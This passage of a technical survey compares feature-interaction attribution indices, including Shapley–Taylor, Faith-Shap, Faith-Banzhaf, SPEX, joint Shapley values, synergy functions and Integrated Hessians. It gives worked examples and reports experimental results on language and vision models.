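The Shapley–Taylor index has the right total and gives single features in F the scores one would expect from F's formula. It does this by leaving most of the game's values out of the scores for small sets. At order 2, the score of a single feature is v({i}) − v(∅), regardless of the feature's effect when others are present. For a model with 20 features, the 20 single scores depend on only 21 of the 1,048,576 subsets. In the film-review test, the score of a single word is the difference between the model's output when every other word is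 blank and its output when all words are blank, and few models were trained to handle either input.

The scores also change sharply with the order. Each feature of F has a score of 3 at order 1, where the index is the Shapley value, and 1 at order 2 and above. Each pair has a score of 2 at order 2 and 0 at order 3, where the triple has a score of 6. The order-2 explanation alone doesn't show whether a pair score of 2 reflects a real two-way effect, as in H, or a share of a larger interaction, as in F. Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that the top-order scores include all the larger interactions, and reply that the Shapley value does the same at order 1. A higher order reduces the problem but requires more computation and a longer explanation.

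Tsai and colleagues think the damage is greater than that. A Shapley value accounts for every subset a feature could join, and they see no reason why also computing pair scores should reduce a feature's own score to its effect on an empty input. They also argue that the top-order scores can fail to describe the subsets in between, because these scores must make up the rest of the total after the smaller sets have received theirs. In an 11-player game they built to show this, the index gives every player and every pair a score of zero, although most groups of players earn something.

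## Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf

The central requirement of Tsai and colleagues is that interaction scores predict v on subsets of intermediate size, which the Shapley–Taylor axioms do not include. They start from the description of the Shapley value as the best weighted linear fit to v, then fit a polynomial instead. One choice of weights gives Faith-Shap, which satisfies interaction efficiency, and another gives Faith-Banzhaf, which does not.

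### The Shapley value as a linear fit

Suppose we want to predict v(S) from a constant plus one number for each feature in S:

v(S) ≈ E(∅) + Σ over i in S of E(i).

There are 2^d subsets and only d + 1 numbers to choose, so an exact match is usually impossible. Weighted least squares chooses the numbers that minimise

Σ over S of μ(S) · [ v(S) − E(∅) − Σ over i in S of E(i) ]²,

where the weight μ(S) sets how much an error on S counts. The solution is the Shapley value if the weights are

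μ(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ]

for every subset except the empty set and the full set, and infinite for those two. An infinite weight turns an approximation into a constraint, because any error there would cost more than all the others combined. The fit must therefore give E(∅) = v(∅) exactly, and the scores must sum to exactly v(N) − v(∅). In this description, efficiency is a condition on the weights.

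The finite weights are largest for very small and very large subsets. With 11 features, a subset of one feature has 126 times the weight of a subset of five. If all subsets have equal weight instead, the regression gives the Banzhaf values.

The idea predates its use in machine learning. Tsai and colleagues trace the Shapley weights to Charnes and co-workers in 1988. KernelSHAP, a standard program for estimating Shapley values, solves this regression on a sample of subsets.

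### From a line to a polynomial

To score interactions, Tsai and colleagues add a term for every set of up to ℓ features, where ℓ is the order of explanation. The scores now minimise

Σ over S of μ(S) · [ v(S) − Σ over T ⊆ S with |T| ≤ ℓ of E(T) ]².

A Faith-Interaction index is any rule that solves a regression of this form. Every weight must be positive, since zero weights can leave several solutions tied. Only the empty and full sets may have infinite weight, because too many exact constraints could contradict one another. The weights matter only when v contains interactions among more than ℓ features, since otherwise the regression can fit v exactly.

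Three of the four interaction axioms then become simple to check:

- **Interaction linearity** holds for every choice of weights.
- **Interaction symmetry** holds exactly when μ(S) depends only on the size of S.
- **Interaction efficiency** holds exactly when the empty and full sets have infinite weight.

The null player axiom is more demanding. If we rescale the weights to sum to 1, we can treat them as the probabilities of drawing each subset at random. A feature that never changes v may still get a score from the regression if its presence depends on which other features are present, because including it helps to correct errors elsewhere in the fit. This cannot happen if the feature's probability of being present, given the others, is a linear function of how many others are present. Multiplying a term of order below ℓ by a linear function gives only terms of order ℓ or less in the other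 features. The fit already contains those terms, so including the null player does not improve it.

A linear function has two coefficients, and Tsai and colleagues prove that two free parameters are exactly what remains. Finite weights satisfy linearity, symmetry and null player if and only if they have the form

μ(S) ∝ Σ for i from |S| to d of (−1)^(i − |S|) · C(d − |S|, i − |S|) · g(i),

with g(0) = 1 and, for larger i,

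g(i) = Π for j from 0 to i − 1 of [ a(a − b) + j(b − a²) ] / [ a − b + j(b − a²) ].

In the formula, g(i) is the probability that a random subset contains all of i particular features. So g(1) = a is how often one feature appears, and g(2) = b is how often two appear together. Choosing a and b determines all the weights, which are all positive if 1 > a > b ≥ a² > 0.

### One more axiom, two indices

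With a = 1/2 and b = 1/4, each feature is present or absent as if by an independent coin flip, so all subsets have equal weight. The resulting index is Faith-Banzhaf. For three or more features, Tsai and colleagues prove that it is the only Faith-Interaction index that satisfies linearity, symmetry, null player and a further axiom:

- **Generalised 2-efficiency**: if features i and j merge into a single feature [ij], the score of S ∪ {[ij]} equals the score of S ∪ {i} plus the score of S ∪ {j}, where these are the largest sets scored.

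(For single features, this is the 2-efficiency axiom that characterises the Banzhaf value.) For example, in the three-way model F with c = 6, Faith-Banzhaf gives 3 to each of the pairs {1,3} and {2,3}. If we merge features 1 and 2, the joint effect of the merged feature and feature 3 is 9 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 6, the sum of the two scores.

Faith-Shap, which is the Shapley value at order 1, lies at the other end of the family. As b rises towards a, it becomes almost certain that the features are either all present or all absent. The weights of the empty and full sets grow without limit relative to the rest, and the remaining weights approach the Shapley weights for any value of a. Tsai and colleagues prove that Faith-Shap is the only Faith-Interaction index satisfying interaction linearity, symmetry, null player and efficiency.

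Both indices have closed forms in the Möbius coefficients. Write s for the size of S and t for the size of T. For Faith-Shap,

E(S) = a(S) + (−1)^(ℓ−s) · [ s/(ℓ+s) ] · C(ℓ, s) · Σ over T ⊃ S with t > ℓ of [ C(t−1, ℓ) / C(t+ℓ−1, ℓ+s) ] · a(T).

For Faith-Banzhaf,

E(S) = a(S) + (−1)^(ℓ−s) · Σ over T ⊃ S with t > ℓ of (1/2)^(t−s) · C(t−s−1, ℓ−s) · a(T).

Each score starts from the set's own Möbius coefficient and adds a share of every interaction too large to have a score. The share is positive for sets of size ℓ, negative for sets one smaller, and continues to alternate in sign as the sets shrink. Faith-Shap's constant is always v(∅) because the factor s is zero for the empty set, but Faith-Banzhaf's constant can differ from v(∅).

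The scores of the largest sets are also averages of discrete derivatives. Under Faith-Banzhaf, they are the Banzhaf interaction scores. Faith-Shap includes each feature outside the set with probability t, as in the Taylor series for the Shapley–Taylor index, and averages the joint effect over t with weights proportional to t^(ℓ−1)·(1−t)^(ℓ−1). At order 2 the weight is 6t(1 − t). Unlike Shapley–Taylor's 2(1 − t), this weight is largest when half the other features are present and falls to zero at both extremes. Fumagalli and colleagues note that smaller sets have no equally simple formula under Faith-Shap.

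### The three-way model at order 2

F has few enough subsets to solve the Faith-Shap regression by hand. By symmetry, every single feature gets the same score p and every pair the same score q. Efficiency requires 3p + 3q = 9, so q = 3 − p. With one feature present, the fit predicts p and the true value is 1. With two present, it predicts 2p + q = 3 + p and the true value is 2. The Shapley weights are equal for all six of these subsets, so the quantity to minimise is

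3·(1 − p)² + 3·(1 + p)² = 6 + 6p².

The minimum is at p = 0, which makes q = 3. For general c, the scores are 1 − c/6 and c/2.

Faith-Banzhaf also gives each pair c/2 = 3, but gives each single feature 1 − c/4 = −0.5 and has a constant of c/8 = 0.75. Its scores and constant sum to 0.75 − 1.5 + 9 = 8.25, but the true output is 9. The next table compares F with the predictions from three sets of order-2 scores.

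| Features present | F | Faith-Shap | Faith-Banzhaf | Shapley–Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.75 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 8.25 | 9 |

The squared errors over all eight subsets sum to 4.5 for Faith-Banzhaf, 6 for Faith-Shap and 12 for Shapley–Taylor. Faith-Banzhaf has the smallest total because it is defined to minimise this sum.

The drawback of the better fit is that the three-way term changes the single-feature scores. It lowers each from 1 to 0 under Faith-Shap and to −0.5 under Faith-Banzhaf, although the term has no effect until all three features are present. The interaction distribution axiom forbids this, so Shapley–Taylor leaves the single-feature scores at 1. The regression lowers them because it has to represent the three-way term through the pairs. If each pair scores 3 and each single feature still scores 1, the prediction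 for two features is 5 instead of 2, and only lower single-feature scores can reduce it.

With c = 12, Faith-Shap gives each feature −1, as n-Shapley does, and Faith-Banzhaf gives it −2, although no feature ever lowers F. Faith-Shap's negative scores are closer to zero than n-Shapley's only for larger interactions. In a unanimity game on ten features, Faith-Shap gives each feature about −0.15 and each pair about 0.05, while n-Shapley gives each feature −0.4. Because a Faith-Shap score of 0 or −1 can badly misrepresent what a feature does when read alone, it is safest to read the scores together, as coefficients in a formula that predicts v.

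In the same unanimity game, Faith-Banzhaf also poorly approximates the prediction that the user wants explained. That prediction, the output with all ten features, is 1, but Faith-Banzhaf's scores and constant sum to only about 0.05. The full set is the only one of the 1,024 subsets with a non-zero value, and it barely affects the fit because all subsets have equal weight. Faith-Shap avoids this error by giving the full set infinite weight.

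### Is faithfulness a fifth axiom?

Tsai and colleagues present Faith-Shap as the index that follows from the four standard axioms without an artificial fifth. They regard the recursive and interaction distribution axioms as ways to make the index unique, whereas faithfulness is a property that the Shapley value already has and that people already want from an explanation. Faithfulness also makes every score depend on all the subsets.

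Restricting the choice to solutions of a regression is logically a fifth requirement, though. At order 2, infinitely many indices satisfy the four axioms, and this restriction leaves only one. The n-Shapley values also satisfy the four axioms, and only the restriction excludes them. Tsai and colleagues' table of axioms has a column for it, next to the recursive and interaction distribution axioms. Kim and Lee (2026) call it the "faithfulness axiom" in *TT-FSI*.

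The claim that Faith-Shap is a more natural extension of the Shapley value is partly convincing. The Shapley value is the best linear fit under its weights, while the recursive and interaction distribution axioms place no restriction on order-1 scores. But the Shapley value is also an average over random orderings, and the Shapley–Taylor index extends that description just as directly, so which extension seems natural depends on the description one starts from. The regression also assumes squared error, which is not part of any of the four axioms.

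Faithfulness has a practical advantage over the rival axioms because users can test it. They can hide some features, run the model and compare its output with the prediction from the scores. The result depends on which feature subsets the test uses and whether it weights them as the index does.

### Eleven players

The 11-player game that Tsai and colleagues use against the Shapley–Taylor index describes people working on a task. Nobody can do the task alone. In a group of two or more, each person contributes 1, but every pair has a probability p of failing to cooperate:

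v(S) = 0 if |S| ≤ 1, and |S| − p·C(|S|, 2) otherwise.

They argue that a sensible explanation should give each person about 1 and each pair about −p. The scores at order 2 are:

| Index | One person, p = 0.1 | Pair, p = 0.1 | One person, p = 0.2 | Pair, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.09 | 0.95 | −0.19 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 1.08 | −0.11 | 1.08 | −0.21 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
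| Shapley interaction | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 0.51 | −0.11 | 0.01 | −0.21 |

At p = 0.2, the gains and losses cancel for the full group, so v(N) = 0. Every Shapley value is then zero, although a group of five or six people earns 3. Shapley–Taylor also gives only zeros, because each person earns nothing alone and the pair scores must then sum to zero. Faith-Shap still shows that people contribute and that pairs reduce each other's contributions. For a group of s ≥ 2 people, its prediction is too low by s(11 − s)/220, which is at most 0.14. Its only large error is predicting 0.95 for a person working alone, who in fact earns nothing.

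The game favours a regression, because a simple order-2 formula describes all but 11 of its 2,048 subsets. Shapley–Taylor's single scores are also correct, since a person alone earns nothing. Its positive pair scores at p = 0.1 are harder to defend, because every pair makes the group less productive than the sum of its members, except for the first two people, who need each other to start.

Tsai and colleagues' second game has increasing returns. Eleven members of a family can each run a wind turbine that earns 3 units. Building s turbines costs s + 2·log(s + 1), except that a single turbine is free because the family already owns one. Faith-Shap gives each pair 0.07 and Faith-Banzhaf gives it 0.09, and these positive scores fit the falling cost per turbine. The Shapley interaction index gives −0.12 and Shapley–Taylor gives −0.29. These negative scores reflect the free turbine, a real effect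 that occurs only in the smallest groups, since one member alone earns 3 and two together earn only 1.8.

### Estimating the scores from a sample

To estimate Faith-Shap without computing v for every subset, Tsai and colleagues draw subsets with probabilities proportional to the Shapley weights, then solve the regression on that sample subject to the two exact constraints. They add a penalty that pushes small scores to zero. The regression uses each model run to estimate all the scores.

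They tested this on BERT, a language model, trained to judge IMDB film reviews by their first two sentences, and on a boosted-tree model that predicted the success of a Portuguese bank's marketing calls from 17 features. For 50 reviews of 15 words each, and for the bank data, they computed the exact pair scores from every subset. They then counted how many model runs each index needed before the average squared error of its estimated pair scores fell below 0.001.

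| Index | IMDB reviews | Bank marketing |
|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 887 | 894 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 2,781 | 7,368 |
| Shapley interaction | 3,960 | 10,422 |

The gap reflects the estimation methods as well as the indices. Faith-Shap was estimated with the penalised regression, while the other two were estimated from random orderings, a slow method that Fumagalli and colleagues later improved on with their SHAP-IQ estimator. SHAP-IQ can also estimate Faith-Shap, but its estimates then no longer sum to v(N) − v(∅).

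The word pairs with the strongest interactions in the reviews are mostly easy to interpret. In "I have Never forgot this movie", "Never" and "forgot" each have a negative score, but their interaction is 0.818. "Only" and "good" each have a positive score, but their interaction is −0.375. "Headache" and "instead" both lower the rating, and their interaction of 0.396 shows that they partly repeat each other. Tsai and colleagues report that Shapley–Taylor and the Shapley interaction index find similar pairs, and that the indices differ mainly in whether the single-word scores are meaningful.

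Exact computation for models with few features has also improved. Kim and Lee noticed that each Möbius coefficient's weight in the closed form depends only on the sizes of S and T, so their algorithm can process the features one at a time and track only two counts. For 14 features at order 3, it computes exact Faith-Shap scores in 25 milliseconds, compared with about 7 seconds for a direct implementation and 2 seconds for the shapiq library. At 16 features, shapiq ran out of memory because it built a table with 2^d rows and 2^d columns. The new algorithm handles 20 features in about 8 seconds, not counting the time needed to evaluate v on all 1,048,576 subsets.

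Obtaining those values is now the obstacle, and Kim and Lee put the limit at about 25 features. *shapiq* (2024) provides precomputed values only for benchmark games with up to 16 players. By comparison, a paragraph of text can easily contain several hundred words.

### Hundreds of features

A 1,000-word text has 499,500 pairs of words and more than 166 million triples, so a regression cannot include a term for each. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids listing them by assuming that only a few interactions matter, and its method relies on a special property of Faith-Banzhaf.

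Any game is a weighted sum of parity terms, one for each set T of features. The parity term of T is +1 if an even number of its features are present and −1 if an odd number are. The weights are the game's Fourier coefficients. When all subsets count equally, the parity terms are uncorrelated, so dropping some doesn't change the best weights for the others. The best fit of order ℓ therefore keeps the coefficients for sets of up to ℓ features and drops the rest. Kang and colleagues show that Faith-Banzhaf is this shortened sum, rewritten in terms of features being present together. In F, the only dropped term has a coefficient of size 0.75, so every Faith-Banzhaf error in the earlier table has size 0.75.

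SPEX searches for the large coefficients as follows:

1. It runs the model on carefully chosen groups of masked inputs. Each group yields sums of many coefficients, and if large coefficients are rare, most of the sums contain at most one of them.
2. It changes the masks by a known pattern, which flips the sign of a coefficient or leaves it alone, depending on which features are in its set. A series of such changes yields a string of signs that identifies the set.
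3. It subtracts the coefficients it has found from the sums and repeats the search.

The patterns come from an error-correcting code like those used in digital communication, so the method can identify a set even when many small coefficients add noise. In the main experiments, it used about 16,000 model runs for the shortest inputs and about 43,000 for inputs of roughly 1,000 to 2,000 words.

Kang and colleagues compared SPEX with the existing indices by masking features at random and measuring how well each explanation predicted the model's output. Their measure was R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and negative for anything worse than always guessing the average. They used film reviews, with words as features, and HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require facts from several documents, with sentences as features. These are the results for the order-2 indices and SPEX:

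| Input | Faith-Banzhaf | Faith-Shap | Shapley–Taylor | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 16–31 words | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.90 | 0.82 | −0.30 | 0.93 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.63 | −19.14 | did not finish | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.66 | −2.28 | did not finish | 0.67 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.59 | 0.32 | did not finish | 0.57 |

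None of the older interaction indices could run on longer inputs. SPEX still scored 0.71 on reviews of more than 1,000 words, compared with 0.59 for Banzhaf values and −17.31 for Shapley values.

These results do not show that Faith-Banzhaf is the better index for every purpose. The test weights all masks equally, as does the objective that Faith-Banzhaf minimises, whereas Faith-Shap must match the model's output on the full input and gives more weight to very small and very large subsets. The estimation methods also differed, so some of the poor scores may come from sampling error. For a 100-word input, nearly all random masks keep between 35 and 65 words, so a high R² means that the explanation predicts the model's behaviour on text with about half its words missing, which may differ from its behaviour on the original text.

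A case study by Kang and colleagues shows what interactions can add to Shapley values. They gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. Shapley values attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative four-way interaction among these two occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

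A smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, was right 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the puzzle's last sentence, an irrelevant remark about not having stretched. Deleting that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%. This check is useful because it tests the explanation by changing the input.

It is less clear whether people can use such explanations. Kang and colleagues warn that reading interactions by hand is slow. They also found that SPEX recovered more of the HotpotQA sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary than order-3 Faith-Shap or Faith-Banzhaf did. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotators marked a flat list, while SPEX outputs combinations, so this agreement doesn't show that people would understand the combinations. It rates SPEX as highly transferable between models but notes that the tests cover only a handful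 of datasets.

### Fewer model runs

Running a large language model tens of thousands of times takes a lot of compute. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold by using a second regularity, that important interactions usually contain smaller important ones. Butler and colleagues removed one feature from each of the most important interactions that SPEX had found in a review task and an image-captioning task, and more than 80% of the resulting smaller sets were also among the most important. Decision trees suit this structure because they add one feature at a time, so ProxySPEX fits boosted trees to the model's outputs on randomly masked inputs and extracts the Fourier coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set. In simulations, the trees fit less well when a model's large interactions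 did not build on smaller ones.

Butler and colleagues also applied the method to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the components that let the model combine information from different words. They treated each head as a feature and measured the model's accuracy on history questions with different heads switched off. Interactions between heads in the same layer mattered more in the deeper layers. The model kept more of its accuracy when they removed heads according to the interaction scores than when they used single-head scores.

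Butler and colleagues give formulas that convert Fourier coefficients into Faith-Banzhaf or Faith-Shap scores. The Faith-Banzhaf formula is a short sum over sets of up to ℓ features. The Faith-Shap formula also uses the coefficients of larger sets and multiplies them by powers of 2 that grow with set size, so small errors in those coefficients can become large errors in the scores.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* removes the Fourier step. Each leaf of a decision tree applies when certain features are present and others are absent, and a game of that kind has simple Möbius coefficients. The paper's algorithm can therefore compute any index that weights Möbius coefficients by size, including both faithful indices, in one pass over the leaves. ProxySPEX's extraction time can grow as 4 to the power of the tree's depth, so it must use shallow trees or discard terms.

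The paper tests the algorithm on order-2 Faith-Banzhaf scores for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It uses 200 photographs with captions, each with about 60 to 72 features, and between 1,000 and 100,000 model runs. It judges the scores by adding and removing features in order of importance and tracking CLIP's output. The tree-based estimates beat both ProxySPEX and the direct regression used in earlier work on CLIP. A further step that corrects the trees' errors made the computation about ten times slower without improving the scores. The paper recommends that step mainly for games with fewer than 30 features.

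## Joint Shapley values and synergy functions

The Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap indices both score a set of features by its interaction, which is the effect that its smaller subsets don't explain. Joint Shapley values score a set by everything its features contribute when they are added at the same time. Synergy function methods also use interactions, but they first split the model into pure interactions and then treat how to divide each one as a separate, explicit choice.

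### Features that arrive in groups

Harris, Pymar and Rowat (2021), in *Joint Shapley values*, restate Shapley's axioms with sets in place of single features. Linearity and efficiency are the same as for the other indices. The rest are:

- **Joint null**: if adding the whole set T never changes v, whichever other features are present, T scores zero.
- **Joint anonymity**: relabelling the features relabels the scores and has no other effect.
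- **Joint symmetry**: T and T′ score the same if they add equal amounts to every set that overlaps neither, and if each adds nothing once a member of the other is present.

Without the second condition in joint symmetry, no index can satisfy the axioms. In a two-feature game worth 1 whenever feature 1 is present, feature 2 scores zero, and {1} and {1,2} would have to tie at 1/2 each. In a game worth 1 whenever either feature is present, {1}, {2} and {1,2} would tie at 1/3 each. But under linearity and joint null, the pair's score can depend only on what it adds to the empty set, which is exactly 1 in both games, so its score must be the same in both.

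With the condition in place, Harris and colleagues prove that exactly one index satisfies the axioms for each order of explanation k:

φ(T) = Σ over S ⊆ N∖T of q(|S|) · [ v(S ∪ T) − v(S) ].

Linearity and joint null force this form, a weighted sum of what T adds. Anonymity makes the weights depend only on the sizes of S and T, and joint symmetry removes the dependence on T. Efficiency then fixes the numbers, starting from q(0) = 1 / [ C(d,1) + … + C(d,k) ]:

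q(r) = [ Σ for s from max(0, r−k) to r−1 of C(r,s)·q(s) ] / [ Σ for i from 1 to min(k, d−r) of C(d−r, i) ].

These weights are probabilities in a variant of the random ordering. Each step adds a group drawn at random from all non-empty groups of at most k remaining features. The weight q(r) is the probability that the process reaches a particular set of r features and then adds a particular group.

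For three features at order 2, six groups could come first, so q(0) = 1/6. After one feature has arrived, three groups could follow, so q(1) = 1/6 · 1/3 = 1/18. Two given features can arrive together or one at a time in either order, so q(2) = 1/6 + 2/18 = 5/18. In the three-way model F with c = 6, a single feature adds 1 when it joins the empty set or one other feature, and 7 when it joins both others. Its score is 1/6 + 2/18 + 35/18 = 20/9. A pair adds 2 when it joins the empty set and 8 when it joins the third feature, so its score is 2/6 + 8/18 = 7/9. The six scores sum to 9.

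### High scores without interaction

The pair's score of 7/9 does not measure an interaction. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) writes the discrete derivative of a pair as its joint contribution minus the contributions of its two members. Joint Shapley values leave out the subtraction. Of the 7/9, the members' separate effects account for 4/9 and the three-way term for 3/9. The same calculation for the other two models, G (no interactions) and H (pairs only), shows how misleading a naive reading would be:

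| Model | Each single feature | Each pair |
|---|---|---|
| F (three-way term) | 20/9 | 7/9 |
| H (pairs only) | 17/9 | 10/9 |
| G (no interaction) | 15/9 | 12/9 |

The pairs score highest in the model that has no interactions. *shapiq* therefore treats measures of joint contribution and interaction indices as separate families. *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (2025) defines one of each, so that the sum of a pair's individual Shapley values equals its joint contribution plus its synergy. In the paper's example, two pairs have Shapley values summing to 1. The pair with a synergy of 1/2 has a joint contribution of 1/2, and the pair with no synergy has a joint contribution of 1.

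Joint Shapley values also violate the interaction null player axiom. If a model of three features uses only the first, that feature scores 5/9 at order 2, and its pairs with the two unused features score 2/9 each. Harris and colleagues accept this because adding such a pair changes the model's output.

In return, the index gives a score of zero to groups that have no effect together. Harris and colleagues simulated the model x1 + x2 on data where x2 always equals 1 − x1, so the output never varies. Each feature scores 0.122 alone, but the pair scores zero. An interaction index would also give this pair zero, because the model is additive. When each of two features would raise the output by itself but the pair together changes nothing, the joint score is still zero, but the interaction score is negative, as Harris and colleagues point out. The joint scores can therefore miss effects that the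 features have alone. If v is 1 with exactly one of two features and 0 with both or neither, every joint Shapley value at order 2 is zero, whereas Shapley–Taylor gives 1 to each feature and −2 to the pair.

A group's score is the average amount it adds on arrival multiplied by the chance that it arrives as a group, so the size of a score also needs careful interpretation. For three features at order 2, that chance is 5/9 for a single feature and 2/9 for a pair. Dividing a pair's score by 2/9 gives the average amount it adds, which is 3.5 in F, 5 in H and 6 in G. With more features or a higher order, any one group is less likely to arrive, and the scores shrink. In a random forest for Boston house prices, the average absolute score for the share of lower-status residents fell from 2.47 at order 1 to 0.63 at order 2 and 0.42 at order 3. That feature and the number of rooms had the third-highest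 score of any set at order 2, as one would expect of the two most important features. Shapley–Taylor ranked the same pair sixteenth.

Harris and colleagues also trained a small neural network on film reviews, with 1,004 words as features, and interpreted its joint scores as signs of grammar. For instance, "disappointed" scored −0.00002, while "won't" and "disappointed" together had a tiny positive score, which they call negation. But "won't" alone scored +0.00006. In a model with no interactions, a pair's joint score has the same sign as the sum of its members' effects, so this pair would still score positive. Showing that the network had learned negation would require an interaction index.

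### Splitting a function into pure interactions

Möbius coefficients describe a game at one input. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, let the input vary, so that each coefficient becomes a function. Fix a baseline x′, and write x_S for the input that keeps the features in S and sets the rest to the baseline. The synergy function of S is

φ_S(x) = Σ over T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · f(x_T).

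For f = a + b·x1² + c·sin x2 + d·x1·x2² with a baseline of zero, the four synergy functions are the four terms. Each is a pure interaction, meaning that it depends on every feature in its set and no others, and is zero whenever one of those features is at its baseline. A pure interaction of one feature is that feature's separate effect. Every function splits into pure interactions in exactly one way.

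Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that this is the only way to score all sets of features that satisfies efficiency, null player and two further axioms:

- **Linearity of zero-valued functions**: adding a function in which S scores zero leaves the score of S unchanged.
- **Baseline test for interactions**: if f stays constant when only the features in S move away from the baseline, S scores zero.

The proof does not require the symmetry axiom. Let f_S be the function f(x_S), which ignores every feature outside S. The difference f − f_S is zero whenever only the features in S change, so S scores zero in it and has the same score in f as in f_S. In f_S, any set with a member outside S scores zero by the null player axiom. Once the scores of the smaller sets inside S are known, efficiency determines the score of S. Induction from single features therefore determines the score of every set.

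The result depends on how one removes features. With a baseline of zero, the output of x1·x2 at the input (1,1) is entirely interaction. If one instead averages over independent features with a mean of 1/2, the output of 1 splits into a constant of 1/4, separate effects of 1/4 each and an interaction of 1/4. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* extends the construction to any method of removal, and proves that every valid additive decomposition arises in this way. An attribution method consists of three choices: which behaviour of the model to explain, how to decompose it, and which coefficients combine the parts into scores. Synergy functions settle only the second choice, and they require a baseline that represents absence, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn acknowledge some models lack.

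### Rules for dividing a large interaction

At an order k below the number of features, pure interactions among more than k features have no scores of their own, so any linear index is a rule for distributing them. Shapley–Taylor divides each of these interactions equally among sets of exactly k features. Recursive Shapley applies the Shapley value to its own output. At order 2, it gives each single feature 1/9 of a three-way interaction and each pair 2/9, because a pair can come up in either order. (Counting each pair once and rescaling would give all six sets 1/6, as in the version that Dhamdhere and colleagues discuss.) With shares of 1/9 and 2/9, F has scores of 5/3 and 4/3, compared with 1 and 2 under Shapley–Taylor.

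Recursive Shapley also splits interactions that have scores of their own. It assigns half of every two-way interaction to the two single features, which violates the baseline test. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn fix this by assigning each interaction of up to k features to its own set and applying the recursive rule only to larger interactions.

The shares can be unequal in versions of Shapley–Taylor that weight the orderings unequally. Each k-member subset of a large interaction then receives a share equal to the probability that its k features come last. If feature 1 always comes first and feature 3 last, the pair {2,3} receives all 6 units of F's three-way term. The total is still 9, but symmetry no longer holds.

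Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that each standard rule belongs to a unique linear index. This uniqueness is weaker than Shapley's because the theorem takes the rule as given. Their framework makes the choice of rule explicit but does not settle it, and they doubt that a single best method exists.

### Continuous inputs and monomials

All the rules so far use only the model's output with each feature either at its actual value or at its baseline. For x1^100·x2 at (2,2), the Shapley value therefore splits the output of 2^101 equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find that unsophisticated, and prefer Integrated Gradients, which follows the straight line from baseline to input:

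IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫ ∂f/∂x_i ( x′ + t(x − x′) ) dt, for t from 0 to 1.

Integrated Gradients splits a monomial in proportion to its exponents, so x1 gets 100/101 of x1^100·x2. It is debatable whether this is fairer than an equal split. Resetting either feature to zero makes the output zero, which favours equal shares. The exponents also depend on how someone recorded the data. If the feature is z = x1^100, the same model is z·x2, and Integrated Gradients splits it equally.

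A rule for whole synergy functions is too coarse for such methods, because they treat x1²·x2 and x1·x2² differently. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add a continuity axiom, which requires the scores for Taylor polynomials around the baseline to approach the scores for f as the polynomials approach f. For analytic functions, which equal their Taylor series, linearity and continuity mean that how a method divides monomials determines all its scores. Networks with smooth activations such as the sigmoid are analytic. ReLU networks, whose units output max(0, x), are not, although smooth functions can approximate them closely.

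The table gives the shares of x1·x2·x3² at (1,1,1), with a zero baseline and order 2. Integrated Hessians is Integrated Gradients applied twice, and Sum of Powers is a new method from Lundstrom and Razaviyayn.

| Rule | {1} and {2}, each | {3} | {1,2} | {1,3} and {2,3}, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Recursive Shapley | 1/9 | 1/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 |
| Sum of Powers | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
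| Integrated Hessians | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Sum of Powers is thus the gradient counterpart of Shapley–Taylor, and Integrated Hessians is the gradient counterpart of Recursive Shapley. In F, where every exponent is 1, each gradient method gives the same scores as its counterpart.

### Integrated Hessians

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, start from the fact that a feature's Integrated Gradients score is itself a differentiable function of the input. One can therefore ask how much feature j contributes to the score of feature i. For two different features the answer is

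Γ_ij(x) = (x_i − x′_i)(x_j − x′_j) · ∫∫ αβ · ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j ( x′ + αβ(x − x′) ) dα dβ,

with both integrals from 0 to 1. The pair's score is Γ_ij + Γ_ji, and Γ_ii is the feature's own effect. All the terms sum to f(x) − f(x′), and a feature that interacts with no other keeps its full Integrated Gradients score.

The drawback is the same as for Recursive Shapley. In the product x1·x2 at (1,1), the pair gets 1/2 and each feature gets 1/4, although neither feature has any effect alone. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's augmented version first assigns interactions of up to k features to their own sets, so it gives the pair the full 1.

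ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, and the method would find no interactions. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation, SoftPlus, when they compute the explanation, without retraining the network. More smoothing makes the integral easier to estimate but moves the smoothed network further from the original.

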